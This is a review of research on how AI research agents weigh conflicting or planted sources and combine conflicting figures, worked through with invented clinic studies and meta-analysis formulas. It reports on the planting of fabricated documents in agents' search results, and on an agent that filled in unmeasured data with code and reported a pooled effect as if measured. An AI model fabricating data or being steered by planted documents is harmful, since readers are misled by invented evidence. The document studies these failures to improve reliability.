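Simply repeating a source's text can overturn models' preference for reputable sources. Schuster and colleagues set a government source against a social media account and showed the account's table twice. Every model then favoured the account, although the second copy came from the same account and added no information. The average shift was 30 points. It was 34 points when the second copy came from a different account, but only 6 when a single table named two accounts in its heading, so an extra source had little effect unless the text was repeated.

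Sensitivity to repetition is a serious weakness in a program that reads the web, where many pages may repeat the same underlying evidence. Prompting the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning a small Gemma model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by almost four-fifths.

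Real web pages produced a similar result. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) asked four models disputed yes-or-no questions, then gave them documents that all opposed their first answer. The models changed their answer on 63 to 68 percent of questions when the documents were distinct, and on 70 to 77 percent when they were paraphrases of a single document. When the models did change their answer, though, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases (about 1.3 to 1.5 on average, against 1.7 to 2.2).

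Evidence from actual research products is harder to interpret. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited the deep research modes of Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open-source agent from Salesforce. They grouped the passages each agent retrieved by similar content and checked which groups the agent used. Among the groups most relevant to the question, the agents ignored 84 percent of the small ones and 74 percent of the large ones. All six systems ignored a larger share of the small groups. Zhan and colleagues call this "Homogeneity Bias", a preference for evidence that many passages repeat.

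The method of counting may explain part of the gap. A cluster counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a larger cluster had more chances to be counted. An agent with no preference for repetition, using each passage with an independent probability of 5 percent, would ignore 90 percent of clusters with two passages and 74 percent of clusters with six (0.95² and 0.95⁶). The controlled experiments are therefore better evidence that repetition persuades models.

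Zhan and colleagues also found that agents used far fewer passages from late in a run than from early on, sometimes even as the search results became more relevant. This "Anchor Effect", as they call it, could mean that agents favor their first findings, or just that the early searches had already answered most of the question. The neglected passages didn't necessarily contradict the ones the agents used. But Naphade controlled the order of documents and also found that the first ones influenced the answer more than the last. If an agent reads study B first and study C much later, B's 12 percent figure will probably influence the answer more.

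### A stated answer against records that need working out

For some questions, no reliable page states the answer. For example, a buyer might want to know which supplier both held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The certificates are in one register and the delivery times in another, so someone has to combine them. If a trade magazine names a supplier as the answer, an agent can either check that claim against the registers or accept it.

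In *DRNOISE* (2026), researchers from three universities in Hong Kong and mainland China built 100 tasks of this kind. In each task, two separate sets of records lead to the same correct answer, which no single record states. The agent attempts every task twice, and the only difference is that the second collection contains an additional document that states a wrong answer outright. For the supplier question, the records point to Brindle Components, but the added magazine review names Orison Fabrication.

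The paired design distinguishes agents that can't solve a task from those that could solve it but abandon the solution. The table gives the results for five models in the same search agent, averaged over three runs. The last column covers only tasks that the model solved without the misleading document.

| Model | Correct without the document | Correct with it | Solved tasks on which the model switched to the false answer |
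|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost the least accuracy only because it solved so few tasks to begin with. The other four models lost most of their accuracy because of a single document among many. A second research agent, MiroFlow, fell from 70 to 22 percent with GPT-5.4, so the problem isn't limited to one agent design.

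The researchers call the pattern "verification inertia". An agent that has found a direct answer doesn't reliably gather the underlying records, compare them with the claim and act on the result. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the misleading document and 4.5 with it, and the share of tasks on which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16 percent. Every run with the misleading document still retrieved at least one truthful record. In some runs GPT-5.4 had records that refuted the false answer and gave that answer anyway.

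*DRNOISE* expresses these two ways of failing in one equation. Let r be the probability that the agent finds a refutation before it stops. The probability d of giving the false answer is then

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

where δ₀ is the probability of giving the false answer without having found a refutation, and δ₁ is the probability of giving it after finding one. More searching can raise r, but only better use of the evidence lowers δ₁.

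Even an agent with δ₁ = 0 can fail often. Suppose checking takes m stages, the agent stops with probability s before each one, and it accepts the misleading document's answer whenever it stops early. It then gives the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. With four stages and a 30 percent chance of stopping before each, that is 76 percent. Without the misleading document, the same agent could score perfectly, because it would have no reason to stop early. This example is constructed, and nobody has measured s or m for a real agent, but it shows how an agent can be both highly capable and very unreliable.

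In further tests, GPT-5.4 was much more accurate when a source stated the correct answer directly. The researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer as plainly as the misleading document stated the wrong one, and accuracy rose from 12 percent in the comparison run to 63 percent. When they supplied all the relevant records in the prompt, so that GPT-5.4 didn't have to search, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly despite the misleading document.

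Instructions also helped. A general request to verify the answer raised accuracy only from 12 to 28 percent. Telling the agent to check summaries against underlying records raised it to 67 percent, but an ordinary user wouldn't know to include that instruction, because it described the trap the researchers had set.

### A claim that arrives just before writing

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether full reports adopt false conclusions. They used their framework, MisKnow-Agent, to produce credible-looking documents that supported a known falsehood, and added these to the agents' private search results without putting anything on the public web. They ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each on 100 research tasks. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it just quoted or refuted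 it.

None of the reports reached the false conclusion without the added material, but an average of 54.7 percent did with one misleading document. Adding more documents made little difference, as the average was 61.0 percent with three and 58.3 percent with five. The rates for documents near the top and near the bottom of the search results differed by less than two percentage points.

The timing of the document mattered far more. In a separate experiment, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 percent of reports when they received the document before starting research, 44.2 percent when they received it during research, and 85.5 percent when they received it just before writing. These figures are not comparable with the 54.7 percent, which comes from a different set-up.

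Later research may contradict a claim that arrives early or push it out of the notes. WebThinker, which condenses its evidence and writes section by section, adopted early falsehoods in 27.7 percent of reports, about half of DeerFlow's 53.3 percent. It lost this advantage when the falsehoods arrived just before writing, adopting them in 87.7 percent of reports, compared with 83.3 percent for DeerFlow. WebThinker apparently did better with early falsehoods because it had more opportunities to drop them during research, not because it was better at rejecting them when it wrote the report.

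This is compatible with the finding that products neglect late evidence. Zhan and colleagues counted all the passages that agents retrieved late in a run, many of which may never have influenced the report, whereas Zhu and colleagues introduced a relevant claim at the last moment. An agent may well use little of what its last searches return and still be strongly influenced by a claim that reaches the writing stage. For example, if a final search for "recent figures" returns only study C, the report could switch to 30 percent after an hour of research that pointed to 12.

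In both experiments, full research agents also adopted claims from doubtful sources less often, but adopted those from authoritative sources only slightly more often than those from ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues found average adoption rates of 61.0 percent for documents from supposedly high-authority institutions, 57.7 percent for medium and 46.2 percent for low. In all six combinations of agent and model, agents adopted documents in the form of research papers most often and social media posts least often. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 84.0 percent of previously solved tasks when the claim came from a trade magazine, 82.7 percent when it came from an official audit, and 54.3 percent when it came from an anonymous forum post. The forum post was also worded more tentatively, which may account for some of the difference.

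Google's Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to the documents' authority. It adopted the false conclusion in 54 percent of reports when the documents had high authority and in 8 percent when they had low authority. Zhu and colleagues supplied the documents as local files because they couldn't alter the product's web search, so the rates may not apply to pages it finds itself.

### Agreement with what the model already knew

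A model may also favour the source that matches what it learned in training, though earlier findings on this are mixed. Zhu and colleagues cite *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), among other work, as evidence that misleading text in the prompt can override what a model has learned. Schuster and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models favoured passages that agreed with their training.

The two findings are compatible if a model's memory matters most when the documents disagree. Naphade asked four models about 1,600 disputed questions, with an average of 4.5 documents supporting yes and 4.7 supporting no. Overall, the models changed their initial answer on only 10 to 22 percent of questions. When all the documents opposed that answer, as in the repetition experiment, the models changed it roughly two-thirds of the time or more.

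Keeping the initial answer can be reasonable, since it may have been right and the documents were almost evenly split. But a research agent that does this can cite the four or five pages that agree with its training and ignore the rest. The conclusion will look well sourced, and the reader won't be able to tell that the model favored it before searching.

Documents seem to have somewhat less influence on the answers of larger models. Naphade tested ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and fitted the curve y = 0.180x^−0.097. The variable x is the model's size in billions of parameters, and y is the average change in the probability of "yes" after a model reads the documents. The curve declines modestly, from 0.18 for the smallest models to 0.12 for the largest, and the results scatter widely around it.

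Naphade also reports a change of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, which probably understates how much reading affected the model's answers. The figure nearly equals the difference between the model's average probability of "yes" before reading (0.681) and after (0.688), and in such a difference, shifts towards yes and towards no cancel out. The model changed its answer on 12 percent of questions.

The experiments on source labels and supplier records used invented people and companies, so the models' memory can't explain the results. Repetition and directness can therefore affect a model's answer even when it has no memorized facts about the subject.

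### How far planted falsehoods resemble honest disagreement

When researchers plant a false claim, they know which side is wrong and can count an error each time a system adopts it. That scoring doesn't work for honest studies that disagree, such as the clinic studies, because "12 percent" and "30 percent" are both accurate accounts of what a study found.

The planted documents also had unusual advantages. They addressed the exact question, whereas an honest study often answers a slightly different one. In the main *DRNOISE* experiment, only the false side stated its answer outright. Honest studies normally state their results, so the version with a direct report on each side is closer to a disagreement between honest studies. In that version, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer on 36 percent of the tasks it had solved without the misleading document (29 of 81), compared with 84 percent in the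 main version.

In some of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the agent may not have encountered conflicting sources. Some of the false conclusions concerned a method or event that doesn't exist. Ordinary web pages rarely deny something nobody has heard of, so the agent may have accepted the only claim it found. That would be a failure to verify, and only weak evidence of how agents treat two competing studies.

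Defences against misleading documents also work poorly for studies like C. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models had each identified as misleading after a search, so a focused check can expose them. A similar check on study C would only confirm that the study exists and found 30 percent, and the reader would still need to know how it defined a shortage.

Timing, directness and repetition probably also influence which source wins in ordinary disagreements, because their effect doesn't depend on the claim being false. If an agent accepts a planted answer because it is convenient, there is no obvious reason it would treat a convenient honest answer differently. But the adoption rates for planted answers shouldn't be used as estimates for ordinary disagreements. The experiments with real web pages on disputed questions are a closer match, although they allowed only yes-or-no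 answers.

### Choosing wrongly and choosing silently

A report can follow the wrong source, and it can follow a source without telling the reader that another one disagrees. Either fault can occur without the other. The sentence "Orison Fabrication met both conditions, according to a trade magazine, although delivery records show a late shipment" picks the wrong supplier but includes the evidence a reader needs to notice the mistake. The sentence "12 percent of clinics have a drug shortage" may give the best available figure, but it doesn't tell the reader that study C disagrees.

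The experiments on agents mainly measured the first fault. *DRNOISE* graded only the final-answer field, so an agent got no credit for explaining the contradiction elsewhere in its response. When Zhu and colleagues counted reports that adopted a false conclusion, they included those that mentioned contrary evidence. Neither result therefore shows how often agents followed one source without saying so.

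Schuster and colleagues came closer to measuring the second fault when they repeated their test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Without source labels, the models had two equally plausible tables about a fictional entity and no basis for choosing between them. Seven of the 13 models nevertheless gave the third option a probability below 4 percent, and the highest figure was 59 percent, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Many models evidently choose a source even when they have no grounds to, at least when they must answer immediately and can't reason or explain.

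An agent with better judgment might still not disclose what it rejected, and one that disclosed every conflict it noticed could still miss some by ending its search too soon. In the comparison run, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 68 tasks it had previously solved, and it had retrieved a complete set of records on only 10 of them. On many of the other 58, it may not have known enough to describe the conflict.

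Asking the model which source it followed is an unreliable remedy. Naphade had Llama-3.1-70B name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model was right on 26 percent of 200 questions, compared with about 11 percent expected from guessing among nine or so documents. So when a model writes "this conclusion rests mainly on study B" in a report, it may have relied more on another source, even if study B does support the conclusion.

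### When choosing is the agent's job

A defender of silent selection could reply that people use an agent to read and weigh pages for them, and that every search turns up material that deserves no mention. For example, the records settle the supplier question, so a report that simply named Brindle would serve the buyer better than one that presented Brindle and Orison as competing views.

That defence works only if the agent chose its source for a reason the reader could check and would accept. The agent could reasonably prefer delivery records to a magazine's summary that they contradict, or a newer count to the one it replaces. It could also follow the source that fits a criterion the user set, for instance by asking only about clinics that have completely run out of a drug. No reader would accept that the agent chose a page because it repeated the words of the question or arrived last.

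Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of publishers suits every context, because outsiders can capture or lobby an institution, and marginalized people can be more credible on some matters than the official account. A health ministry might record a drug as in stock once it has shipped, while the nurse at the clinic knows it never arrived. The agent may still be right to prefer the ministry's record, but it should first find out how each source got its information.

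Wan and colleagues discuss a more cautious policy, in which agents would summarize both sides of conflicting evidence or ask for the user's preference instead of settling the conflict themselves. The drawback is that the user has to do more of the work. That matters most for a system that must answer yes or no, and much less for a long report, which can disclose the conflict and still reach a conclusion.

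Even when the choice is sound, the report should disclose and explain it if a well-informed reader would still take the rejected source into account. The explanation should be about the evidence, because the model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong and readers can't confirm which study influenced the answer. They can open study C and confirm that it counts partial shortages.

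## What happens when sources give different figures?

Many published figures that seem to conflict measure slightly different things, and a report can often resolve the conflict by stating what each figure counts. If the figures do measure the same thing, well-tested statistical methods can combine them. Research agents sometimes do neither. In *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) had two annotators classify 500 failed answers from nine models. In 18 percent of the failures from the four strongest models, and 14 percent of those from the other five, the agent had silently followed one of several conflicting sources. There is no comparable measurement of how often agents silently average conflicting figures.

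### Why figures differ

Two figures that appear to describe the same thing can differ for at least seven reasons. The examples in this table are invented.

| Reason | Example | Effect of stating the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 percent of clinics had a shortage in 2022, 18 percent in 2025 | Both figures can be right |
| Definition | 12 percent had run out of a drug, 30 percent had at least a partial shortage | Both figures can be right |
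| Population | 12 percent of all clinics, 25 percent of rural clinics | Both figures can be right |
| Unit | 12 percent of 500 clinics, 60 clinics | The figures turn out to be equal |
| Method | 12 percent when managers answer by phone, 16 percent when inspectors check the shelves | The gap makes more sense, but the true share is still unknown |
| Sampling error | 10 and 12 percent in two random samples of the same clinics | The gap remains, but chance could easily produce it |
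| Mistake | 12 percent in a study, 21 percent in an article that swapped the digits | One figure has to go |

Figures can appear to conflict only because they differ in date, definition, population or unit. *DataRecycle* (2026) describes a system that compiles tables from web pages and must sort out such differences before filling a cell. In one example, it collects figures for cumulative capacity. One page gives 116,800 megawatts, which equals 116.8 gigawatts. Another gives 32.5 gigawatts, but that is the capacity added in a year, so the system moves it to a different column. Averaging the two figures would give about 75 gigawatts, which is plausible but measures neither cumulative capacity nor annual additions.

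The system also merges values that differ only in precision, such as "larger than three", 3.5 and 3.54. It drops values that belong to a different entity. If a contradiction remains, it shows the user the competing values and their sources.

Differences in definition are easy to miss when two counts have the same name. *Beyond source attribution* (2026) examines a database that a language model built from scholarly literature on Yue, the branch of Chinese that includes Cantonese. For the variety spoken in Xinyi, the linguist Ye Guoquan counts nine tone categories and eight tone values. If both numbers are recorded in the database as "tone count", Ye appears to hold two incompatible views, and an agent that averaged the numbers would report 8.5 tones.

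Differences in method are harder to deal with. The phone survey and the shelf inspection are meant to measure the same share, so their figures can't both be right, and at least one is probably biased. Naming the methods helps readers decide which figure to trust, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Conflicting figures are hardest to reconcile when one of them is a mistake. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found one web page that gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another that gives 27 August. At least one page is wrong, so the agent has to trace where each date came from or report both.

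### When combining figures is legitimate

Averaging is the right way to reduce sampling error. If two studies measure the same share in the same population and differ only by chance, the combined estimate will usually be closer to the true value than either one alone. Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies, relies on this.

To be pooled, studies must measure the same quantity and use separate data. Pooling a study with a news article about it would make the result look more precise than it is. Each study also needs a believable standard error, which many web pages leave out. An agent that averages percentages without their standard errors gives a survey of 50 clinics the same weight as a census.

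The simplest method, the fixed-effect model, assumes that all the studies estimate one true value. Each estimate xᵢ gets a weight equal to the inverse of its variance, wᵢ = 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard error, so precise studies count for more. The pooled mean M and its standard error are

M = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ and SE(M) = 1 / √(Σwᵢ)

Cochran's Q measures whether the estimates are more spread out than chance would explain:

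Q = Σwᵢ(xᵢ − M)²

If k studies all estimate the same value, Q should be somewhere around k − 1, its degrees of freedom. I-squared expresses the excess as a percentage of Q:

I² = 100% × (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Negative I² values count as zero. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) uses a common scale on which an I² of up to 25 percent is low and one above 75 percent is high. It switches to a random-effects model when the p-value of the Q test is below 0.10.

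A random-effects model allows the true value to vary from study to study. It first estimates the variance of those true values, tau-squared. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), a study of software agents, uses the classic model of DerSimonian and Laird, in which

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

Again, negative results count as zero. The model then computes a new weighted mean, M*, with its own standard error:

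M* = Σwᵢ*xᵢ / Σwᵢ* and SE(M*) = 1 / √(Σwᵢ*), where wᵢ* = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

Unlike the fixed-effect mean, the new mean estimates the average of a distribution of true effects rather than a single fixed effect, as *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) explains.

### The three clinic studies

The three clinic estimates (10, 12 and 30 percent) each have a standard error of 2 points, so each has a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.25. Because the weights are equal, the pooled mean is the plain average, 17.3 percent. Its standard error is 1/√0.75, or about 1.15 points, and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. Q is 0.25 × (7.33² + 5.33² + 12.67²), or 60.7. The table compares these results with those for studies A and B alone.

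| | A, B and C | A and B only |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 17.3% | 11.0% |
| Fixed-effect 95 percent interval | 15.1% to 19.6% | 8.2% to 13.8% |
| Q (degrees of freedom) | 60.7 (2) | 0.5 (1) |
| I² | 97% | 0% |
| τ² | 117 | 0 |
| Random-effects 95 percent interval | 4.9% to 29.8% | 8.2% to 13.8% |

The fixed-effect interval for all three studies contains none of their findings. It is also narrower than any single study's interval, because the formula treats the three conflicting results as measurements of the same number.

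The random-effects interval at least reflects the disagreement, but it is still too narrow because three studies give only a very rough estimate of τ². *Psychological and behavioural responses* applies the Knapp-Hartung adjustment, which partly accounts for this. Here the adjusted interval would run from −10 to 45 percent, which includes impossible values because a share of clinics can't be negative.

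A better reason not to pool the figures is that study C uses a wider definition. It counts clinics with any shortage, while the other studies count only clinics that have completely run out of a drug. Visiting every clinic in the country would remove most sampling error but not this difference. The share with any shortage can't be lower than the share that have run out, and it will be higher if even one clinic has only a partial shortage. A mean that mixes the two definitions also depends on which studies happen to be available. If a second study used C's definition and also found 30 percent, the pooled mean would rise from 17.3 to 20.5 percent without any change in the clinics.

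Q and I² don't reliably detect differences in definition. Suppose study C had found 13 percent instead of 30. Q would then be 1.2 on 2 degrees of freedom and I² would be zero, so the results would look suitable for pooling even though the definitions still differed. An agent therefore has to compare definitions before it calculates anything. *DoAtlas-1* (2026) describes a system for medical evidence whose rules require this order. The system looks for conflicts only among claims it has already aligned as comparable, and within each such group it flags effects in opposite directions, intervals that don't overlap, and too much spread overall.

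A large Q is a good reason to reread the sources. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), on errors in datasets drawn from scientific papers, recommends a closely related measure from physics, the Birge ratio, √(Q/(k − 1)). Consistent results give a ratio of about 1, and the three clinic studies give 5.5. A high ratio should prompt a check for mixed conditions before anyone calls a value wrong. In the clinic example, that check would lead to C's definition.

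Grouping the studies by the definition they use removes nearly all of the excess, since A and B alone have a Q of only 0.5. *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (2026) also recommends grouping similar studies before pooling within each group. But C is alone in its group and may differ from A and B in other ways, such as its region or survey method, so the split doesn't prove that the definition caused the gap.

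### Declared pooling and silent averaging

A report could present these results as follows: "Studies A and B, which count only complete shortages, give a pooled estimate of 11 percent (95 percent interval 8 to 14). Study C, which also counts partial shortages, found 30 percent." Neither A nor B reported 11 percent, but the reader knows which studies went into the figure, why C did not, and how to repeat the calculation, which an unexplained average would not show.

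*AutoSynthesis* (2026), an agent system for meta-analysis, discloses its pooling in a similar way. In a test on studies of persuasion by language models, it reported a pooled effect for 15 estimates from one type of study design, with an interval and an I² of 89.4 percent, so a reader can see that the estimates disagree strongly. It also recalculates its overall result with each study left out in turn. For the clinics, this would give 21 percent without A, 20 percent without B and 11 percent without C, showing how much the result depends on C.

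Stating the method used to combine figures doesn't make the result reliable if the figures themselves are unreliable. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by an agent using the model MiniMax M3. When the agent tried to get one study's results, the page-reading tool replied that the numbers were in images it couldn't read and that it wouldn't make them up. The agent then wrote code that filled in the missing averages from assumed baselines and fragments of text. It pooled them and reported an effect of +0.29 at one dose, with a 95 percent interval of −0.07 to +0.94. The interval appeared to show the uncertainty in real data, but some of the data had never been measured. The agent did label the step a "reconstruction", and some of its figures were genuine. Such fabrication was rare in that evaluation.

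Standard errors need checking for the same reason. If study C's page misprinted its standard error as 0.2 instead of 2, the formula would give C 100 times its proper weight, and the pooled mean would rise from 17.3 to 29.6 percent.

A range is often better than a pooled figure if the report attributes both ends. When a report says "from 10 percent in study A to 30 percent in study C, which also counts partial shortages," readers can pick the end that suits their purpose. If it says only "between 10 and 30 percent," they may assume that the truth is probably around 20, which none of the studies supports. They may also mistake the range for a confidence interval, since it looks a lot like the random-effects interval of 4.9 to 29.8 percent. That interval estimates a mean, while the ends of the range are the lowest and highest findings.

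### What systems do with conflicting figures

Early research on summarizers treated averaging as the goal. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested whether summaries reflect the combined result of their inputs, using film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and medical reviews from Cochrane, an organization that reviews clinical trials. For films, they used a separate model to rate how positive each summary sounded, then compared the ratings with the share of critics who liked the film. The correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4, 0.84 for summaries written by people, and between 0.44 and 0.79 for the other models.

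The models tested, which are now outdated, were less reliable when the inputs changed. Shuffling the reviews altered how positive the summary sounded, even though the order carried no information. When DeYoung and colleagues removed some of the positive or negative reviews, the summaries generally changed less than they should have, and the correlation between GPT-4's summaries and the remaining reviews was only 0.68.

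DeYoung and colleagues wrote that a summary of mixed reviews should convey that critics disagreed, but their measure captured only the average. "Half the critics loved it and half hated it" and "a passable film" could get the same rating, though only the first shows that critics disagreed. A summarizer trained to score well on this measure could learn to report the average without mentioning the disagreement.

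In a newer experiment, models had to settle on a single number. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, for example of customer retention. They expressed each answer as

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the figure from the source under study, and c is the mean of the other sources. A score of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 that it followed the one under study. When that source stood alone and gave valid statistics, the models' average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.72. In one case, the other sources put retention at around 82 percent and an analyst claimed 49 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an estimate of 52 to 55 percent, which no source had given.

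The analyst's figure came with an impossibly narrow confidence interval. Sonnet flagged the interval as suspicious but still gave the figure significant weight. Across the models, average scores were nearly as high with impossible statistics (0.24 to 0.67) as with valid ones. So even when a model combines figures, the weight it gives each one may reflect how rigorous the source looks.

These scores don't measure silent averaging in reports. Pradhan and Goley asked for one estimate, so a figure between the sources was a reasonable response. An average score of 0.5 could also come from a model that followed one side in half its answers and the other in the rest.

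*DEEPWEB-BENCH* more closely resembles a research agent's work. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent fills in a table of 64 answers, covering eight questions about each of eight entities, usually companies. The agent can search the web and open pages, and may answer with a precise value, a range or "not available". The best configuration, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program, scored 33.4 percent overall, and the weakest, Kimi K2.6, scored 16.8 percent.

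One question was about the change in the average selling price of cars from XPeng, a Chinese manufacturer. Two authoritative sources gave different prices because they defined the market segment differently, so the reference answer was a range, from −8 to −3 percent. MiniMax M2.7 opened both sources but gave only the higher value, as a single precise number, and scored zero. The instructions had explicitly allowed a range.

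The 14 and 18 percent are shares of failures, not of conflicts, so they don't give the probability that an agent will hide a disagreement. Stronger models fail less overall, so silently choosing one figure can make up a larger share of their failures without happening more often.

A benchmark's reference answers can contain the kind of numerical conflict it is meant to test. For the carmaker BYD, Xie and colleagues give a gross profit of 38,200 yuan per vehicle. They derive it from segment revenue of 602 billion yuan, a margin of 20.2 percent and 4.27 million deliveries, but those numbers give about 28,500 yuan. They fault GPT-5.5 for using total revenue of 777 billion yuan instead, although that would give about 36,800, which is within their accepted range of 35,000 to 42,000. A misprint in one of the published inputs may explain the mismatch.

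Many benchmarks avoid such conflicts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, excludes numeric questions if any source's answer differs from the reference answer by more than 5 percent. This cut the set from 1,117 questions to 1,073. It makes grading fairer, but a high score then does not measure how well a model handles conflicting figures.

A summarizer can also follow a rule that prevents silent averaging at the note-taking stage. *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) splits long financial reports into short claims and instructs a model to merge two claims only if they express the same proposition and agree on details such as the entity, the metric and the reporting period. Claims with conflicting values, periods or trends stay separate. For the clinics, this rule would keep 10, 12 and 30 percent as three entries, each with its source. It would also prevent a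 model from pooling A and B at this stage. That is sensible, because the writing step can still pool them openly but can't recover figures missing from the notes.

Zhou and colleagues report that the complete system produced more faithful summaries than competing systems on a set of English financial reports. Because the system also links figures to their explanations and plans the text in advance, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the merging rule. The rule was designed for repeated claims within one document, and web pages with conflicting figures are less likely to state their metric and period in the same way. Keeping figures apart in the notes also doesn't guarantee that the final text will include them all.

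None of these studies counts averaged, selected and disclosed figures separately, so it remains unknown how often research agents average figures without saying so. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* has no category for this. If an agent answered the XPeng question with −5.5 percent, the midpoint of the range, annotators would probably label it "hallucinated precision", which means giving a precise value where only a range is justified. That category made up 22 percent of failures among the four strongest models and 38 percent among the others, but it also includes numbers that the agent invented or took from a poor source.

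Some indirect evidence suggests that models rarely average conflicting figures when they answer from memory. Pan and colleagues asked 32 models about facts for which they had verified at least two conflicting accounts. An answer that gave only an average would match none of the accounts and count as a failure. The three strongest models failed on 2.2 to 2.7 percent of questions. But many of the questions didn't call for a number, and no model had conflicting documents to summarize.

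Measuring silent averaging directly would require the agent's notes as well as its report. If a report gives a figure of "about 11 percent of clinics", the agent may have averaged A and B or copied the figure from another page.

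## How do incompatible claims end up in one consistent account?

A writer can make conflicting sources appear to agree by averaging their figures. Changes to the wording of claims can have the same effect while looking like ordinary editing, as when the writer cuts a condition to save space or joins two rival theories with a phrase such as "building on this work".

Singha Roy and colleagues have made the most detailed measurement of the result. In October 2026, they reported that 23 to 93 percent of the main conclusions in research reports were materially stronger or broader than the cited pages warranted, depending on the system and the set of questions. Some of these conclusions concealed a conflict between sources, but they didn't count how many.

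### Five changes that remove a conflict

The examples in this table return to the clinic studies and add some other invented findings.

| Change | What the sources contain | What the report tells its reader |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a condition | Study C found a shortage in 30 percent of clinics, counting partial shortages. | "30 percent of clinics have a drug shortage." |
| Widening the scope | In one survey, 25 percent of rural clinics had run out of a drug. | "A quarter of clinics run out of drugs." |
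| Making rival theories complementary | One paper blames careless ordering and argues that clinics have enough money. Another blames underfunding and finds nothing wrong with the ordering. | "Careless ordering and underfunding together cause shortages." |
| Inventing a trend or cause | Study A found 10 percent and study C found 30 percent, using different definitions. | "Import delays pushed shortages up from 10 to 30 percent." |
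| Moving the contrary finding away | Study B found 12 percent and study C found 30 percent. | The summary gives 12 percent. Eight pages later, a paragraph on survey methods mentions that study C "obtained a higher figure". |

Two findings can often both be right because they hold under different conditions, so omitting those conditions can also create a conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, give the example of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The trial found that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. If another trial found no benefit after two years, its result would be compatible with the 26-week result but would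 contradict the summary. An agent working from the summary would face a conflict that isn't in the evidence, and might resolve it by dropping one of the trials.

Presenting rival theories as complementary is harder to notice, because the report can describe accurately what each theory proposes and omit only what each one rules out. Sometimes the theories really are compatible. Cattan and colleagues tested whether answers were complementary by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all of them, and that test works here too. The two papers in the table fail it, since nobody could reasonably believe both that clinics have enough money and that they are underfunded.

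Merging sentences can also create false links. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting invented content in model output, gives a constructed example in which a bank expands its equities desk in London and opens a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. A summarizer might write that the bank expanded both operations in both cities. The paper treats this as a different error from omitting a qualifier, and a checker that looked only for a missing "may" would not catch it. Merging claims in prose leaves no record of what was lost, unlike formal belief merging, which combines contradictory claims by stated rules.

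### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy and colleagues call a claim smoothed if it meets three criteria:

- The claim is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
- Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
- As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

The SmoothScore measure takes five steps. In one example, a report forecast that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (training a model on answers that a program can check) would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models.

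1. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words. It keeps any hedge or condition in the same sentence or the sentences next to it.
2. Two agents go through every document the report cites. A support agent collects passages that back the claim, and a skeptic agent collects passages that contradict it, limit it or show another approach succeeding. For the forecast, they found 61 and 77 passages.
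3. The pipeline identifies the aspects of the claim that the documents discuss. For the forecast, these included the gains on tasks with objective checks and the need for a reliable checker.
4. The pipeline files each passage under the aspect it concerns, whichever side the passage supports, so that opposing findings on the same point end up together.
5. GPT-5 reads the sorted evidence and scores the claim from 1 to 5, according to the smallest change that would make it faithful to that evidence.

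| Score | Smallest change needed | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Only details that don't affect the conclusion |
| 2 | Add a caveat | A minor limitation |
| 3 | Revise the scope, comparison or level of confidence | An important qualification |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or call the evidence mixed | Substantial contrary evidence or a decisive limitation |
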